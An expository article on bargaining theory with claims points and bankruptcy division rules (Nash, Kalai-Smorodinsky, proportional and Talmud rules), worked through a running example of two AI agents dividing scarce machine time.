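# Bargaining with claims and reference points besides the disagreement point

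## Disagreement points, claims and reference outcomes

Bargaining theory, a part of game theory, studies how parties choose one agreement when several would benefit them all but they disagree about which is best. Economists use it to analyse wage talks, trade between two states and sales with a single buyer and a single seller. The standard model, from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), describes a negotiation only by what the parties could jointly achieve and what each gets if talks fail.

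In many real negotiations, the parties also make claims based on the past. A union may cite a contract that the firm signed in better years, or a country downstream on a river may cite a century of irrigation. Since the 1980s, theorists have added such claims to Nash's model, and experimenters have tested whether people respect them. The same issue arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on someone's behalf with little supervision and may have to share resources with one another.

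In a simple example, two AI agents, A and B, share the same computers. A has a recorded promise of 120 hours of machine time, and B has one of 60. An outage leaves only 100 hours. If the agents can't agree on how to split them, both get nothing.

### The bargaining problem and the Nash solution

The feasible set, S, contains all the combinations of payoffs the parties could reach by agreeing. Theorists measure payoffs in utility, a number for how much a party values an outcome. If each party values every hour equally, hours can stand in for utility, and S consists of every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 100 or less. The disagreement point, d, lists what each party gets if they reach no agreement, which here is (0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008) points out in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* that an agreement needs everyone's consent, whereas any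 party can bring about d alone by refusing.

Nash's solution is the feasible point that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over disagreement:

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the payoffs under the agreement and neither party gets less than its disagreement payoff. If A gets *a* hours, the product is *a* × (100 − *a*), which peaks at *a* = 50. The Nash solution therefore gives each agent 50 hours.

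A product of gains may look like an arbitrary thing to maximise. Nash's justification was a proof that no other rule meets four conditions:

- No other feasible outcome is better for both parties. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can gain from a change without someone else losing.)
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same.
- Measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the settlement. This is scale invariance.
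- If the parties would choose some outcome from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it, provided d stays the same. This is contraction independence, which older texts call independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof relies on S being convex, meaning that any point between two feasible points is also feasible, which holds if the parties can agree to toss a coin. We can choose units so that d is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2, because a small step from (1, 1) towards such a point would reach a feasible point with a product above 1. So S fits inside a larger, symmetric region whose edge is the line on which payoffs sum to 2. The first two conditions require the choice in that region to be (1, 1), and contraction independence then implies that (1,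 1) is also the choice in S.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine small goods without money. Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, but each person's units are arbitrary, so these numbers don't show that Bill did better. When the parties can also pay each other, and each values money in proportion to its amount, the solution gives them equal money profits. In the machine-time case, hours take the place of money.

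The shape of S also affects the solution. Kıbrıs considers a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over the candidate's tariff on European goods. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution sets the tariff halfway along its possible range. If the candidate is more risk-averse, the tariff falls to a third of the way along it, which benefits Europe, even though the possible tariffs are the same.

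When a solution depends on d, each party has a reason to make failure worse for the other, because a party whose disagreement payoff falls has to settle for less and the other side gains what it gives up. Nash's 1950 model excluded this by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without consent, and Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Theorists have sometimes treated sensitivity to d as a virtue. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) includes among its main axioms *disagreement point monotonicity*, which requires that a party's payoff strictly increase with its own disagreement payoff. It seems reasonable that a party with a good fallback should get more, but a formula that uses only d cannot distinguish a fallback that someone built from one that someone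 else sabotaged.

### The ideal point

Contraction independence is the most disputed of Nash's conditions. According to Thomson's *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* (2022), Nash had misgivings about it by 1953. In 1957 the game theorists Luce and Raiffa objected that some ways of shrinking the feasible set seem to favour one party and should shift the settlement accordingly.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced contraction independence with the requirement that a party not lose when the feasible set grows in a way that leaves the other party's best possible payoff unchanged. The resulting solution uses the ideal point (also called the aspiration point or utopia point), which lists the most each party could get from any agreement that is no worse for the other than disagreement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky settlement is the best feasible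 point on the straight line from d to the ideal point, so both parties achieve the same fraction of their largest possible gain.

In *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, Steinerberger (2026) found the two-party problem on which the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ most, when each party's utility is scaled from 0 at disagreement to 1 at its ideal. The feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). Party 2 can reach its ideal while party 1 gets half of its own, but party 1 can reach its ideal only if party 2 gets nothing. The Nash solution is (1/2, 1) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is (2/3, 2/3). In Steinerberger's reading, the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises party 2's advantage and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution ignores it.

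The choice of solution makes no difference for agents A and B. Either could get all 100 hours, so the ideal point is (100, 100) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is again 50 and 50. If A and B swap promises, so that B holds the one for 120 hours, both solutions still give 50 and 50. The ideal point doesn't reflect the promises because it is calculated from S and d alone. Kıbrıs states the general rule that two negotiations with the same feasible set and disagreement point count as the same problem and get the same solution, however different they are physically. Economists call this welfarism, and critics have long objected to it.

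### The claims point

*Bargaining problems with claims* (Chun and Thomson, 1992) represents the promises with a third element, the claims point c, which lists what each party claims. In the formal statement in *Reference functions and solutions to bargaining problems with and without claims* (Gerber, 2005), c must lie outside S, since otherwise the parties could meet every claim. It must also give every party at least as much as d does, and at least one party more. In the machine-time case, c is (120, 60). The claims total 180 hours, 80 more than exist, and A's claim alone exceeds the supply.

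Gerber adds two conditions in words. The claims are credible or verifiable, and all the parties agree that any fair solution should take them into account. These conditions remove from the model the arguments that take up much of a real negotiation, over whether a claim is genuine and whether anyone else need care about it. A recorded promise largely meets the first condition. The second depends on the other side's attitude, and to describe this Gächter and Riedl (2003), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, borrow two definitions from the economist Ekkehart Schlicht. An entitlement is a right that its holder perceives and is disposed to defend, and an obligation is someone else's claim that one accepts and is disposed to respect. If B does not accept A's claim to 120 hours as an obligation, A's entry in the claims point is little more than an opening demand.

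Chun and Thomson's example, quoted by Gächter and Riedl, is a negotiation between labour and management. The two sides made commitments to each other in earlier talks, but the industry has since declined, the firm's feasible set has shrunk, and the firm can no longer honour all its commitments. Gächter and Riedl give United Airlines as a real example. Under threat of bankruptcy in 2002 and 2003, the airline negotiated temporary wage cuts with its unions that ranged from 29 percent for the highly paid pilots to 9 percent for the relatively low-paid flight attendants. If the old wages were the claims, the parties did not scale them all down by the same percentage. Concern for the lower paid could explain the unequal cuts, but so could differences in what each group stood to lose in a bankruptcy.

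That ambiguity is common. A promise that a court would enforce in full affects what its holder gets if talks fail, so it is already reflected in d and therefore in Nash's solution. In the machine-time case, both agents get nothing if talks fail, so the promises can affect the split only through c.

### Reference outcomes, expectations and outside options

People also use "reference point" loosely for several things that are not claims. Gerber uses the term for any origin from which the parties or an arbitrator measure gains and losses, whether or not it is feasible. The disagreement point d, the ideal point and the claims point c are all reference points in this sense.

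Gupta and Livne (1988), in *Resolving a Conflict Situation with a Reference Outcome*, define a reference outcome as one that is better for the parties than conflict, that is not Pareto optimal, and that all of them agree the settlement should improve on. One example is an old contract that the parties could renew, but that would now leave some possible gains unused. The parties negotiate improvements on a reference outcome, whereas with a claims point they must decide who falls short and by how much.

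A party can hold an expectation without anyone else's agreement. Chun and Thomson's wording does not distinguish expectations from claims, since labour and management arrive "with certain expectations, or with certain claims", but the two enter a model differently. An expectation changes how its holder values the possible outcomes, for instance by making anything below it count as a loss, so it alters the payoffs in the feasible set S. A claim is extra information added to the model, and it does not change those payoffs.

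An outside option is what a party can secure by walking away. In simple models it coincides with the disagreement point, but the two can differ, as in labour disputes. *Wage Bargaining with Time Varying Threats* describes how payoffs during a strike change as the firm hires replacement workers and the strikers find temporary jobs. These are disagreement payoffs because the parties receive them while the dispute continues. A striker who leaves for a permanent job elsewhere has taken an outside option and is no longer bargaining. An outside option sets the minimum its holder will accept, whether or not anyone else thinks it fair.

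The table applies the terms to A and B. The last three rows add facts to the basic case for the sake of illustration.

| Term | Could both parties have it at once? | Whose acceptance does it need? | Machine-time case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point | Yes | Nobody's | 0 and 0 |
| Ideal point | Usually not | Nobody's; it follows from S and d | 100 and 100 |
| Claims point | No | Both parties' | 120 and 60 |
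| Reference outcome | Yes, with room to improve | Both parties' | 50 and 30, if a provisional schedule left 20 hours idle |
| Expectation | Perhaps | Only its holder's | A planned its work around 70 hours |
| Outside option | Does not apply; each party takes its own by leaving | Nobody's | A could get 30 hours from another supplier |

### Claims as an alternative to threats

One clear advantage of basing a settlement on a promise made before the outage is that A cannot enlarge the promise by threatening B. If the split depended only on the promises, A would gain nothing by committing to damage B's work if talks fail. The central question about bargaining with claims is whether this advantage survives in practice. Some solutions that use c, including the proportional solution, still measure gains from d, so a threat may keep some of its force. Agents who know that recorded promises bring hours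 also have a reason to collect promises they do not need, or to overstate the ones they have. And c alone does not determine a split, since there are several defensible rules for dividing too little among valid claims.

Axiomatic theory can settle some of this exactly. Given a formula, one can calculate how far the settlement moves when d or c moves, and one can sometimes prove that no formula has every desired property. The theory cannot establish that anybody will comply. Kıbrıs notes that a bargaining solution can be read as a description of what negotiators will do or as a prescription of the kind an arbitrator might issue. A formula that limits the effect of threats in theory may therefore be useful to an arbitrator but predict negotiators' behaviour poorly. Game theory also lets the parties choose what to claim and what to threaten. It can identify when a party gains by exaggerating,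 but only under the rules of play that the modeller has assumed.

Laboratory experiments test whether claims affect bargaining at all. Gächter and Riedl had pairs of students bargain over a sum too small to cover the claims they had earned. If a pair failed to agree, neither student got anything from the bargaining. The two had equal strategic positions, so any advantage for the student with the larger claim had to come from a sense of entitlement. The design isolates that effect well but is little help in studying threats, because nobody could change the zero payoffs and the experimenters barred threatening messages.

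Disputes over international rivers have stakes that laboratory experiments lack, and the states involved can do each other real harm and often reject each other's claims outright. But it is hard to separate the influence of a claim from that of power in these disputes, because a state with long-established use of the water may also have the stronger army. Tests of AI agents come closest to the case of A and B. They can show whether particular models, under particular instructions, honour, exploit or ignore a recorded promise, though a different model, or the same one working for an owner who rewards hard bargaining, may behave differently.

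## Rules for dividing too little among valid claims

Even if A and B accept each other's promises as genuine, they still have to divide 100 hours between promises that total 180. Economists call this a claims problem, or a bankruptcy problem after its most familiar case. It consists of an amount E, the estate or endowment, and a list of claims, c₁ to cₙ, that add up to more than E. A rule assigns each such problem one division of E, in which nobody receives less than zero or more than their claim. The model has no disagreement point, so threats do not affect the division.

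### Two Talmudic cases

Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, traces the formal study of the problem to a 1982 article by Barry O'Neill, who gathered ancient and medieval disputes and modeled them mathematically. The best-known cases come from the Mishna, the part of the Talmud that dates from about 200 CE. Schecter (2012), in *How the Talmud Divides an Estate Among Creditors*, explains two of them.

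In one case, two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half, and the ruling gives them three quarters and one quarter. The medieval commentator Rashi explained that the person who claims half concedes that the other half belongs to the rival, so only half the garment is in dispute, and the two split that half equally.

In the other, a man dies owing 100 to one creditor, 200 to another and 300 to a third. If he leaves 100, each creditor gets a third of it. If he leaves 300, they get 50, 100 and 150, in proportion to the debts. But if he leaves 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, which is neither equal nor proportional. For some 1,500 years, commentators tried to work out what method could produce all three divisions. *Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) showed that the reasoning of the garment case produces them.

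### Four rules

The proportional rule pays every claimant the same fraction of their claim:

xᵢ = λcᵢ, where λ = E ÷ (the sum of the claims)

In the machine-time case λ is 100/180, so A gets 66.7 hours and B gets 33.3. Csóka and Herings (2021), in *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Rule in Financial Networks*, note that European and American bankruptcy law both apply this principle among creditors of equal standing. Giménez-Gómez, Osório and Peris (2015), in *From Bargaining Solutions to Claims Rules*, quote a justification from an American Mathematical Society column. A judge could invest the estate until it could pay every debt in full, and the present value of those payments equals the proportional division. This argument suits money better than machine time, because unused hours earn no interest.

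The constrained equal awards rule gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than their claim:

xᵢ = min(cᵢ, λ), with λ chosen so that the awards add up to E

One way to apply the rule is to hand out hours equally until the claimant with the smallest claim has received it in full, then continue with the others. A and B each get 50 hours, which is less than either claimed. If B had been promised only 30 hours, B would have received 30 and A would have received 70.

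The constrained equal losses rule makes everyone fall short by the same amount, except that nobody loses more than their claim:

xᵢ = max(0, cᵢ − λ), with λ again chosen so that the awards add up to E

The two promises exceed the supply by 80 hours, so each agent gives up 40. A gets 80 and B gets 20.

The contested garment rule, in its original form for two claimants, follows Rashi's reasoning. Each claimant first receives whatever the other does not claim, and the two then split the rest equally. A's award is

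x_A = max(0, E − c_B) + ½ [E − max(0, E − c_A) − max(0, E − c_B)]

and B's is the same with the letters swapped. B claims 60 of the 100 hours and so concedes 40 to A. A claims more than the whole supply and concedes nothing. They split the remaining 60 hours, which leaves A with 70 and B with 30.

How much the rules differ depends on the supply. The table lists A's hours first and then B's, with the promises held at 120 and 60.

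| Hours available | Proportional | Equal awards | Equal losses | Contested garment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 and 20 | 30 and 30 | 60 and 0 | 30 and 30 |
| 100 | 66.7 and 33.3 | 50 and 50 | 80 and 20 | 70 and 30 |
| 150 | 100 and 50 | 90 and 60 | 105 and 45 | 105 and 45 |

The contested garment rule gives the same division as equal awards when there are fewer than 60 hours to divide, and the same division as equal losses when there are more than 120. Between 60 and 120, B gets 30 hours and every extra hour goes to A. Schecter reports Aumann and Maschler's suggestion that this pattern is related to another Talmudic principle, "more than half is like the whole". A lender who expects to recover little treats any repayment as a gain, while one who expects to recover most of the loan treats any shortfall as a loss.

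### From two claimants to many

Rashi's reasoning does not settle how to divide among three creditors, because it is unclear who concedes what to whom. Aumann and Maschler extended it by requiring consistency, meaning that if any two creditors pooled what they had received and divided it again by the two-person rule, each should get the same amount as before.

The puzzling division of 200 passes this test. The creditors with claims of 100 and 200 receive 50 and 75, which makes 125 between them. Of that 125, the smaller creditor claims only 100 and so concedes 25. The larger creditor concedes nothing. They split the remaining 100, and end up with 50 and 75 again. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division that passes the test for every pair of creditors. The resulting rule, usually called the Talmud rule, has two cases:

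- If E is at most half the sum of the claims, apply constrained equal awards with every claim cut in half.
- If E is larger, give everyone half their claim, then divide what is left by constrained equal losses, using the other halves as the claims.

A and B first receive half their claims, 60 and 30 hours, which uses 90 of the 100. The equal-losses rule gives the last 10 hours to A, because B's remaining claim of 30 is smaller than an equal share of the loss. A gets 70 hours and B gets 30, as before.

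Schecter describes a physical proof of the theorem by the political scientist Marek Kaminski. Each creditor has a glass whose volume equals the claim, with equal top and bottom halves joined by a narrow stem. All the glasses have the same height and, apart from their stems, the same width, and a thin tube connects them at the base. When the estate is poured in, the liquid rises to the same level in every glass, and any two glasses at the same level hold the amounts that the contested garment rule prescribes. Only one level uses up exactly E, so the consistent division is unique.

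Aumann and Maschler also showed that the Talmud rule coincides with the nucleolus, a solution from the theory of coalitions. When it is applied to estates, a group of creditors can count on whatever would remain if everyone outside the group were paid in full. The nucleolus makes the smallest surplus of any group over its guarantee as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Alone, A can count on 40 hours and B on none. Giving each a surplus of 30 hours leaves A with 70 and B with 30.

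### Axioms that separate the rules

All four rules satisfy equal treatment of equals, which requires that claimants with the same claim receive the same amount, but a queue violates it. If A is first in line, it takes all 100 hours, and if B is first, it takes 60 and leaves 40. Averaging over the two orders gives 70 and 30, which is also the contested garment division. This method is called the random arrival rule, and for larger groups it generally differs from the Talmud rule. Thomson reports that if every claimant is copied many times and the endowment is enlarged to match, the average awards approach the proportional ones. A random queue among thousands of agents would therefore come close to proportional division on average, although individual agents could do much better or worse.

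Thomson showed that a weighted average of equal awards and equal losses cannot be extended consistently to larger groups unless all the weight falls on one of the two rules. This rules out compromises such as the simple average, which would give A 65 hours and B 35.

Claims truncation invariance requires that any part of a claim beyond E not affect the division. Nobody can own more than the whole garment, so a claim to one and a half garments should count as a claim to one. Cutting A's claim from 120 hours to 100 has no effect under equal awards or the contested garment rule, but it changes the division from 66.7 and 33.3 to 62.5 and 37.5 under the proportional rule, and from 80 and 20 to 70 and 30 under equal losses. Truncation is harder to defend for debts and promises, because a person who lent 120 has lost more than a person who lent 100, even if only 100 remains. It does limit what a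 claimant can gain by overstating a claim.

The proportional rule is no longer consistent if claims are first truncated at the size of the estate. With debts of 100, 200 and 300 and an estate of 200, the truncated claims are 100, 200 and 200, and the creditors get 40, 80 and 80. If the first two creditors then divided their combined 120 by the same method, they would get 54.5 and 65.5 instead of 40 and 80.

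Under a related axiom, minimal rights first, paying out the conceded amounts before applying the rule must not change the final division. Together with truncation and equal treatment, this axiom implies the contested garment division for two claimants. Truncation reduces A's claim to 100, and receiving the 40 hours that B concedes reduces it to 60. B's claim is also 60, so the two have equal claims on the remaining 60 hours, and by equal treatment each must get 30. The same steps leave two claimants with equal claims whatever the original numbers.

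Other axioms favour different rules. Composition down applies when the supply falls after the parties have agreed on a division. It requires the new division to be the same whether they go back to the original claims or treat the agreed awards as their new claims. Suppose A and B have settled on 70 and 30 by the contested garment rule, and then a further outage leaves only 60 hours. The rule now gives 30 and 30 if they use the original claims, but 45 and 15 if they use the agreed awards, so they would have to argue about which to use. The other three rules avoid this. Under proportional division, for example, both methods give 40 and 20.

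The proportional rule has an advantage when hours arrive in batches, because it is the only rule under which dividing each batch by the original claims gives the same totals as dividing all the hours at once. Under the contested garment rule, A and B would get 70 and 30 hours if 100 were divided at once, but 50 each if the hours came in two batches of 50, because each batch would be split 25 and 25.

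The axioms show which properties each rule lacks, but they do not determine which rule to use. For machine time, the choice depends largely on whether outages come in stages and on how far the agents trust claims larger than the supply. Which rule people prefer is a separate question for experiments.

### The rules as bargaining solutions

Dagan and Volij (1993), in *The Bankruptcy Problem*, turned claims problems into bargaining problems and derived several old division rules from standard bargaining solutions. The feasible set contains every division in which the awards total at most E and nobody gets more than their claim. The disagreement point is zero for everyone.

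The Nash solution then gives constrained equal awards. The product of the awards is largest when they are equal, but if an equal share would exceed someone's claim, that person gets their full claim and the others share the rest equally. The claims act only as ceilings, so A's larger promise does not increase its award, and the Nash solution for A and B is still 50 and 50.

To get the proportional rule, one weights each party's award by its claim. For A and B the quantity to maximise becomes

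x_A¹²⁰ × x_B⁶⁰

At the maximum, moving a little time from one agent to the other leaves the product unchanged. This requires 120/x_A = 60/x_B, so A gets twice as much as B. The derivation is correct, but it gives no reason to expect this outcome from actual bargaining. Weights in the Nash solution often represent bargaining power, and a larger promise does not by itself make A the stronger bargainer.

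Giménez-Gómez and colleagues restated the problem so that the parties bargain over the proportion of each claim to honour. If pᵢ is the share of claim cᵢ that claimant i receives, the feasible set consists of all proportions between 0 and 1 for which

c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ + … + cₙpₙ ≤ E

In one example, three people claim 20, 70 and 110 from an endowment of 100. The Nash solution gives them 20, 40 and 40, which is the constrained equal awards division. These awards cover the smallest claim in full, 4/7 of the middle one and 4/11 of the largest. Because the Nash solution is scale invariant, it gives the same awards whether one measures them in absolute amounts or as proportions of the claims.

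The egalitarian solution, which equalises the parties' gains over disagreement, is not scale invariant. Equalising hours gives A and B 50 each, while equalising the fraction of each promise that is met gives them 66.7 and 33.3. So two agents can agree that both should gain equally and still disagree about the division, because they measure gains differently.

Giménez-Gómez and colleagues also obtained the remaining two rules by changing the point from which the Nash product measures the parties' positions:

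- Measuring down from the full claims gives constrained equal losses. The product is (120 − x_A) × (60 − x_B), and because the two shortfalls must total 80, it peaks when each is 40.
- Measuring up from the conceded amounts gives the contested garment rule for two claimants. The product is (x_A − 40) × x_B, which peaks at 70 and 30.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same division as the proportional rule with truncated claims. Once B cannot receive more than 60 hours, the ideal point changes from (100, 100) to (100, 60), and the division changes from 50 hours each to 62.5 for A and 37.5 for B.

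Economists have also studied whether self-interested claimants would reach a rule's division in a bargaining game. Hagiwara and Hanato (2019), in *Strategic justification in claims problems*, designed a game whose only equilibrium outcome is constrained equal awards. Dagan, Serrano and Volij (1997), in *A Noncooperative View of Consistent Bankruptcy Rules*, designed one that works for a large class of rules. In the second game, a creditor with the largest claim proposes a division, and the others respond in turn. Anyone who accepts takes the proposed share. Anyone who refuses can go to a court, which pools that creditor's proposed share with what the proposer currently holds and divides the total between them by a fixed two-person rule. The only equilibrium outcome is the consistent extension of the court's rule to the whole group. For example, if the court uses the contested garment rule,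 the creditors get the Talmud division.

The game shows how a rule for pairs can determine how a large group divides the money, without anyone imposing the full division. It does not explain where the court's rule comes from, and its creditors respect claims only because the court will. Two AI agents without such a court would need another reason to honour the promises.

### Claims taken as given

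Schecter points out that the two claims to the garment in Rashi's argument cannot both be valid, whereas all the creditors' claims to the estate are valid. Conceding what one does not claim makes sense in both settings. But an equal split of the rest seems more natural when nobody can tell who is right, and that doubt is absent if A and B both hold genuine promises.

The standard rules for claims problems accept every claim as stated. Dagan and colleagues assume that everyone, including the court, knows the claims. Thomson notes that the basic model treats both the claims and the endowment as known and fixed. In practice, he adds, a claim often results from a decision, such as how much to lend to a business, and the lender may have considered how much they would recover in a bankruptcy. He reports a 2013 model by A. Kıbrıs and Ö. Kıbrıs in which the rule affects how much people invest. In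 that model, shifting weight from equal awards to the proportional rule raises total investment, while shifting weight from equal losses to the proportional rule lowers it. The basic model also leaves out claimants who exaggerate their claims or split one claim among several identities.

The endowment can also be uncertain, especially when claimants owe one another. In an example from Csóka and Herings, one firm owes 80 but has assets of only 19 apart from what others owe it, and it pays 35 percent of its debts. A second firm, which would have been solvent if the first had paid in full, can then pay only 90 percent of its own debts. Neither firm's estate is known until the other's payments are known. AI agents that trade promises of machine time could face the same difficulty.

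Finally, the rules divide hours, not utility. If A's last 20 hours are worth far less to it than its first 20, an equal loss of hours is no longer an equal loss of utility, so the choice of settlement must depend on the shape of the feasible set as well as the claims.

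## Bargaining solutions built on a claims point

Chun and Thomson designed their model for dividing utility, whereas the rules for claims problems divide hours or money. A problem in the model is a triple (S, d, c), where S is the set of feasible payoffs, d is the disagreement point and c is the claims point. S is convex and comprehensive, meaning that if the parties can reach a pair of payoffs, they can also reach any lower pair, for instance by leaving machines idle. Some feasible outcome is better than d for everyone.

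Dietzenbacher and Peters (2020), in *Characterizing NTU-bankruptcy rules using bargaining axioms*, point out that Chun and Thomson also allow nobody to claim more than the most they could get in any feasible outcome. A's claim to 120 hours exceeds this limit when only 100 exist. Albizuri, Dietzenbacher and Zarzuelo (2019), in *Bargaining with Independence of Higher or Irrelevant Claims*, proved Chun and Thomson's main theorem without the limit, so A's claim can stay at 120.

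### The proportional solution

The proportional solution starts at d and moves in a straight line towards c until it reaches the edge of S:

x = d + λ(c − d), with λ as large as S allows

For A and B, d is (0, 0) and c is (120, 60), so λ is 5/9 and the agents get 66.7 and 33.3 hours, as under the proportional rule. The solution differs from that rule once d is not zero. If A could still run 20 hours after talks failed, A's claim would exceed its disagreement payoff by 100 hours and B's by 60. At most half of each excess is feasible, so adding that half to the disagreement payoffs gives A 70 hours and B 30.

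They also differ when utility is not proportional to hours. Suppose A does its most valuable work first, so that its utility is the square root of its hours, while B values every hour equally. The proportional solution then gives A 58.2 hours and B 41.8. Each agent gets about 70 percent of the utility it claimed, but A needs fewer than half its promised hours for this. Herrero (1998), in *Bargaining with Claims in Economic Environments*, notes that dividing goods in proportion to claims is not a mechanism in the classical theory, which describes outcomes only by their utilities. A would also get more, 66.7 hours, if it hid its diminishing returns and reported a constant value per hour.

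### Four conditions and a proof

Chun and Thomson showed that only the proportional solution meets four conditions. Two are Nash's symmetry and scale invariance, now applied to c as well as to S and d. The other two are:

- No feasible outcome is better for every party. This is weak Pareto optimality, which still permits an outcome that could be improved for one party at no cost to the other.
- If S grows while d and c stay the same, nobody's payoff falls. This is strong monotonicity.

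Applied to A and B, a short proof by Albizuri and colleagues starts by measuring A's utility in units of 120 hours and B's in units of 60, which scale invariance permits. Both claims are now 1, both disagreement payoffs are 0, and the best equal outcome is 5/9 each.

The next step uses a smaller feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (0.6, 0), (5/9, 5/9) and (0, 0.6). In this set, A can get at most 72 hours and B at most 36. The two agents are in identical positions on the new scale, so symmetry requires equal payoffs, and weak Pareto optimality then requires 5/9 each.

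The last step restores the original set. By strong monotonicity, neither agent can get less than 5/9, and neither can get more without pushing the other below 5/9. The settlement therefore stays at 5/9 each, which converts back to 66.7 and 33.3 hours.

Without a claims point, no solution can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, monotonicity and scale invariance together. Albizuri and colleagues recall that in Nash's model only the egalitarian solution satisfies the first three, and it is not scale invariant. Adding a claims point c removes the conflict because each party's claim rescales with the units of its utility, so that utility can be measured relative to the claim.

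Strong monotonicity is the most demanding of the four. It guarantees that no party loses when S expands, whereas Kalai and Smorodinsky's version protects a party only when the other's best possible payoff stays the same. The stronger version is attractive in practice because no party has a reason to oppose new machines that expand S. But the solution then depends on the shape of S only at the point where the line from d to c leaves it, so new opportunities that favour A alone bring A nothing unless they move that point.

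Chun and Thomson also studied changes in d and c and changes in the number of parties, and were surprised that both approaches led to the proportional solution again. These results are not fully independent of the earlier theorem based on strong monotonicity. In Herrero's restatement, the theorem for varying numbers of parties replaces strong monotonicity with other conditions, including one under which nobody already present gains when newcomers arrive, but it still assumes scale invariance. Someone who thinks the size of each party's loss should count, measured in common units, could reject both theorems because of that assumption.

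### Feasible sets that are not convex

The feasible set S is convex if the parties can choose between outcomes by lottery and care only about expected utility. Lombardi and Yoshihara (2008), in *Alternative Characterizations of the Proportional Solution for Nonconvex Bargaining Problems with Claims*, observe that lotteries are not always possible or reasonable. In one of their examples, a firm pays someone whose effort it cannot observe. Both sides may have expectations based on similar contracts, but their feasible set is generally not convex unless the contract can be random.

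Suppose the provider allots machine time only in blocks of 50 hours, and A and B refuse to draw lots. They can have 100 and 0 hours, 50 and 50, or 0 and 100, or anything lower. The line from the disagreement point (0, 0) to the claims point (120, 60) leaves this set at (50, 25). The proportional solution is therefore still well defined, but it leaves half of B's block idle.

Chun and Thomson's theorem still holds for such sets. Lombardi and Yoshihara also proved that contraction independence, with both c and d held fixed, can replace strong monotonicity.

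The proof for two parties builds a large symmetric set around S instead of a small one inside it. After rescaling, d is (0, 0), c is (1, 1), and the proportional outcome is (α, α). No feasible outcome gives both parties more than α, so if β is the most that either could get, S fits inside an L-shaped set with outer corners at (β, α) and (α, β). The only equal and weakly Pareto optimal outcome in the L is its inner corner, (α, α), so this is the solution there. By contraction independence, it is also the solution in S.

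The L is not convex, and the theorem fails if the conditions apply only to convex sets. Albizuri and colleagues show that on convex sets the constrained Nash solution also satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. This is Nash's solution with the claims as upper limits, and it gives A and B 50 hours each. Lotteries make the feasible set convex, so for agents who can always use them, this theorem alone gives no reason to prefer 66.7 and 33.3.

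The theorem also uses a strong version of symmetry, which requires equal payoffs in every acceptable outcome. Lombardi and Yoshihara allow a solution to name several acceptable outcomes, and in the L one could treat the parties alike by naming both outer corners, each of which is better for one party and no worse for the other than (α, α). The strong version rules this out. If symmetry requires only that the parties be interchangeable, Lombardi and Yoshihara must also assume that a solution names a single outcome, and replace contraction independence with either strong monotonicity or a pair of other conditions.

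*Rational Bargaining* (2026) proposes a further test for sets arising from indivisible items: an outcome that is optimal without lotteries should remain optimal once lotteries are available. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions fail this test. The proportional solution also fails it with the 50-hour blocks, because lotteries would move the settlement from 50 and 25 to an average of 66.7 and 33.3.

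### Should a larger claim bring more?

Under the proportional solution, B's share depends on how much A claims. If A's promise were for 1,000 hours, B would get 5.7 hours instead of 33.3. Albizuri and colleagues study a condition that rules this out, called independence of higher claims. When two parties have the same opportunities in S, the smaller claimant's payoff must not depend on how much larger the other's claim is. They want to protect small claimants from large ones.

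The constrained Nash solution is the only one that satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and contraction independence. Replacing scale invariance and contraction independence with strong monotonicity leaves a solution that gives everyone equal payoffs up to the size of their claim, but this solution depends on the units in which payoffs are measured. So no solution meets Chun and Thomson's four conditions and also ignores higher claims.

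Albizuri and colleagues compare the solutions on a feasible set with corners at (0, 0), (6, 0), (4, 1) and (0, 2), where party 1 claims 2 and party 2 claims 4, twice the most it could get. The proportional solution gives each party 4/9 of its claim, or 0.89 and 1.78. The constrained Nash solution gives them 2 and 1.5, so party 1 gets its full claim while party 2 gets only 0.28 less than under the proportional solution. Under the proportional solution, a very large claim can therefore greatly reduce the other party's payoff even when the claimant gains little.

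If both promises are genuine, though, independence of higher claims oddly gives A nothing extra for a promise twice as large as B's. The condition seems more suitable when large claims are doubtful than when everyone accepts them.

### Equal losses from the claims

Bossert (1993), in *An Alternative Solution to Bargaining Problems with Claims*, proposed measuring from the claims instead. The claim-egalitarian solution is the weakly Pareto optimal outcome at which every party falls short of its claim by the same amount of utility:

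x = c − λ(1, …, 1), with λ as small as S allows

For A and B this gives 80 and 20 hours, as under the equal-losses rule.

The formula can push a party below its disagreement payoff. If A claims 120 hours and B claims 10, their claims exceed the supply by 30 hours. Subtracting 15 hours from each claim would give A 105 hours and B minus 5, so B would have to provide 5 hours of its own and would do better to walk away.

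With two parties, one can end up below its disagreement payoff only if the other claims more than it could get while leaving the first with exactly that payoff. If A claimed only 100, the division would be 95 and 5. With three or more parties, limiting claims in this way doesn't prevent the problem. If three agents claimed 100, 100 and 10 of the same 100 hours, each would give up 36.7, and the third would end up at minus 26.7.

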